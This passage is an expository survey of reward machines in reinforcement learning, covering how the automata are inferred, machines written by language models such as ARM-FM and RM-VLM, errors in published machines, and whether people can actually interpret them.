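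Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues developed ISA, the method that did badly with noisy detectors in the comparison with Prob-IRM, in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). ISA learns a *subgoal automaton*, which has one node for success, one for failure and a logical formula on each arrow, such as "coffee and no broken decoration". Like Prob-IRM, it uses ILASP, in this case to find an automaton with the fewest nodes that fits all the examples. As in the method of Xu and colleagues, an episode that contradicts the current automaton becomes a new example and triggers another search.

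Renumbering the nodes gives a different description of the same automaton. Even three interchangeable nodes can be numbered in six ways, so the program rules out duplicate descriptions to shorten the search.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used the learned automata both to define one option per subgoal and with reward machine methods such as QRM. The agents eventually earned about as much reward as agents with handcrafted automata. When the program revises the automaton during training, an option for reaching coffee should stay useful if coffee is still a subgoal, whereas QRM would have to correct its value estimates for fetching coffee whenever the later stages change.

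### Do inferred states match human concepts?

A person can read an inferred machine if someone has already named the events. The nodes come without names, so the reader must work out from the arrows that u₁ means "has coffee". This is easy with two nodes and gets harder as machines grow. *FORM* (2025) addresses part of the problem by learning machines whose arrows can carry statements about groups of objects, such as "all the yellow checkpoints". An ordinary machine needs a name for each checkpoint and separate nodes to record which ones the agent has visited.

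The smallest machine that fits the examples may also leave out a distinction that people care about, such as the coffee in the earlier locked-office example. Noisy events make it even harder to tell which distinctions are real.

Without named events, people can learn much less from reading a machine. In their paper on CRM and HRM, Toro Icarte and colleagues listed learning the machine and its labelling function together as an unsolved problem. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) does this for small grid worlds. The program is given the rules for movement and the agent's behaviour after each history, but not the events, rewards or machine states. It relies on the fact that if the agent behaves differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states.

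In the four-step coffee episode, the agent goes left at (4, 6) on its first visit and down on its second. The program can infer that the machine changed state in between. It might then assign label 2 to the coffee cell and label 1 to the rest, but a person would have to look at the map to learn that label 2 means "coffee".

Shehab and colleagues prove that a history is long enough if its number of steps equals the number of environment states times the square of the largest number of nodes allowed. For the office and a two-node machine, that is 108 × 2² = 432 steps. Even with complete data, several machines can produce the same behaviour. The program searches for one with the fewest nodes, which may not be the one the designer had in mind.

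### Machines written by a language model

*ARM-FM* starts from a description of the task instead of experience. The system uses foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, to write everything the agent needs:

1. A generator model receives the task in words, along with a picture of the environment, and writes the machine's nodes, arrows and rewards.
2. A critic model checks the draft for missing cases, unnecessary nodes and badly chosen rewards. The generator revises it over several rounds, and a person can replace the critic in any of them.
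3. A model writes a short Python function for each event, which returns true or false. Another prompt asks a critic to check this code.
4. A model writes an instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key", and the system converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Instructions with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

The agent's policy takes the environment state and the embedding of the current instruction as input. Its reward is the environment's own reward plus the machine's. This is the machine for DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal:

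| Node | Event | Next node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | at the goal | u₃ | 1.0 |

No person had to correct this machine, and the models also worked without human help on Craftium, a Minecraft-like world. In another grid task, the first draft didn't account for the agent dropping the key, and a person asked for the missing arrow. In a third grid task, the rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for crossing doors or entering new rooms. For the robot tasks in Meta-World, a person rescaled the rewards because the first values led the robot to grasp an object and then leave it where it was.

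### How well the agents learned

The researchers ran each experiment three times. In the MiniGrid environments, they compared DQN with a reward machine against plain DQN, DQN with a curiosity bonus, and ReAct, in which a language model chooses the moves itself. DQN with the machine did best on DoorKey at every grid size, including on random layouts. On three harder tasks with hidden keys, several doors or an obstacle to move, it earned nearly the maximum reward, while the other methods made no progress.

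In Craftium, the agent has to gather wood, stone and iron before it can mine a diamond, and the environment rewards only the diamond. PPO with the reward machine learned the whole sequence, while PPO alone made almost no progress. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm does tasks such as placing a puck on a shelf. On most of these tasks, SAC with the reward machine succeeded more often than SAC rewarded only for finishing.

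These comparisons show that rewarding subgoals helps a great deal when the environment rewards only the end of the task. No agent used a handcrafted machine, so we can't tell from them how a model-written machine compares with an expert's. The MiniGrid event functions also read the simulator's internal grid. For example, the function for an open door scans every cell, which a robot with a camera couldn't do.

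The state descriptions matter most when one agent has to learn many tasks. The researchers trained agents on up to ten tasks at once in XLand-MiniGrid, a large collection of grid tasks with varying rules. Only the agent with both the machine's rewards and the embeddings kept a high success rate on ten tasks. The rewards alone didn't indicate which subgoal to pursue, and an agent with only the embeddings received too little reward to learn from.

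In the zero-shot test, an agent trained on tasks A and B received a new machine for task C and solved it without further training. Task C was a new combination of subgoals very similar to those the agent had already practised. The test was a demonstration on chosen tasks and did not measure a success rate over many unseen ones.

None of these gains come from counterfactual experience, because the DQN version stores only the real transition after each step, with the actual machine state before and after. Adding CRM would be simple, since DQN is off-policy and the program already detects which events occurred. CRM would add copies of each transition, each with the instruction for a different machine state. SAC could use these copies too, but PPO, which the researchers used in Craftium, could not.

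### Errors in the published machines

The researchers describe the machines as interpretable and easy to modify, and they print them in full along with the code. A careful reader can find problems in several of them:

- In the Meta-World machine, approaching the object pays 0.2, grasping it pays 0.4 and letting go costs 0.4. Letting go returns the machine to u₀, so the robot gains 0.2 each time round and could repeat this, although the researchers state that none of their machines has a loop with a positive total.
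- In the Craftium machine, all four rewards are attached to arrows leaving u₀, but only the arrow for wood leaves that node. Read literally, the machine pays nothing for stone, iron or the diamond. The trained agent learned the whole sequence, so the working version was presumably different.
- In one of the harder MiniGrid tasks, the event "entered goal room" is true whenever the agent is in the five leftmost columns. The name makes sense in any building, but the code works only where the goal room happens to be on the left.

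These errors support the case for readable machines, since anyone can find the first by adding three numbers. A neural network that outputs rewards couldn't be checked this way. But a person had reviewed and changed the Meta-World rewards, and the loop is still in the published machine. The third error can't be found from the diagram alone, because the mistake is in the event's code.

### Measuring whether the machines are correct

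The researchers also had open models of different sizes write machines, code and instructions for 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, with no human corrections. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged the results. Larger models produced correct specifications much more often, and Qwen3-32B was among the best. Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than at writing event code. The judge belongs to the same family as Qwen3-32B and may have favoured its style. It could also have missed the kinds of error found in the published machines.

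Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *RM-VLM*. They had the model Gemma-4-31B write machines for 12 tasks, ten times each, and checked whether each machine was equivalent to an expert's, meaning that the two respond identically to every sequence of events. Of the 120 machines, 114 were equivalent. The other six were malformed, which is fairly harmless because a program can often detect it before training starts. When the model received the expert's list of events instead of writing its own, all 120 machines were correct.

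The instructions in this test were short and precise, such as "Place the cube into the drawer," so the results don't show how often a model would misread a vague request or leave out something the person forgot to mention. Parac, Ardon and colleagues trained their agents on the expert-written machines, so their learning results don't cover the model-written ones.

Those learning results concern detecting events without access to the simulator. The same model identifies which events are true from images, and the agent tracks a belief over machine states in case the labels are wrong. In the robot tasks, the agent opened a drawer and a window 98% of the time. It closed and locked them only 53% of the time, compared with 97% when it had correct labels, because the model was poor at recognising a closed drawer or window.

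On a simple grid, agents trained with these labels did as well as those of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), whose event detector was trained on correct labels. The approach still needs some labelled examples to estimate how often the model makes each kind of mistake.

### Rewards for options, written from instructions

People often care about how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to turn such preferences into two reward functions. One scores the choice of the next option and can depend on the previous one. The other scores the individual moves within an option. In a simulated kitchen, for example, the agent carries apples and eggs to a sink, and it should alternate between them and keep away from a stool while it is dealing with an egg.

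They compared this with a single reward function of the environment state and action, which can't express the alternation because the state doesn't record what the agent carried last. Among the agents that still completed the task, these shares followed every preference as well as possible:

| Environment | Single reward function | Two-level rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue mission | 12.5% | 69.2% |
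| Apples and eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Making a salad | 10.0% | 92.9% |

A reward machine could also express the alternation, with one node for "last carried an apple" and another for "last carried an egg". Qian and colleagues did not test one, so their results show that remembering the previous subtask helps, but not that their method outperforms reward machines.

They also showed videos of the agents to 30 people, who rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the written preferences. For chopping ingredients in the right order, agents with two-level rewards averaged 4.47 and agents with a single reward function averaged 1.70. In the rescue mission, both types of agent got similar ratings for avoiding hazards. The participants judged finished behaviour and did not have to predict what an agent would do or find a mistake in its rewards.

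### Language-model agents

Reward machines seem well suited to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and using software tools, because those tasks often have clear stages. However, no published work from 2026 appears to train such an agent with a reward machine. Related work instead uses state machines to study these agents. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small state machines from records of what language-model agents did, for use in safety audits and monitoring. An arrow from one step to another means that the second directly followed the first in at least one record. The extracted machine describes what an agent tends to do, whereas a reward machine defines what the agent should achieve. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examines whether agents internally track the state of an automaton that they can't see.

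### Do people understand agents better with a machine?

No study appears to have tested whether having an agent's reward machine helps people understand, correct or predict the agent. Papers in this field claim that reward machines are readable far more often than they measure readability.

The closest evidence concerns temporal logic, and it is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that presented formal specifications as interpretable and found that none had tested this on people. They then asked 62 adults to check specifications for a game of capture the flag. Each participant saw a starting position and a set of rules, and had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow them.

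Participants got 45% of the answers right on average. Half the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People tended to approve the specifications, and were usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Those with more experience in formal methods did somewhat better. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, and neither did the complexity of the rules.

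A reward machine might be easier to check, because a reader can follow the arrows one event at a time. The people in this study also had to consider every possible plan at once, which is harder than working out what a machine does next. But someone looking for loopholes in a machine has much the same problem, and a tendency to approve would do the most harm in that case.

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found in *Goals vs. Rewards* that people without expertise could write and interpret reward functions as well as goals, despite strongly preferring goals. The researchers suggest reward machines as a promising way to make rewards easier to use. A direct test could give one group an agent's reward machine and another group only videos of its behaviour, then ask both to predict the agent's next subgoal and find a planted error.
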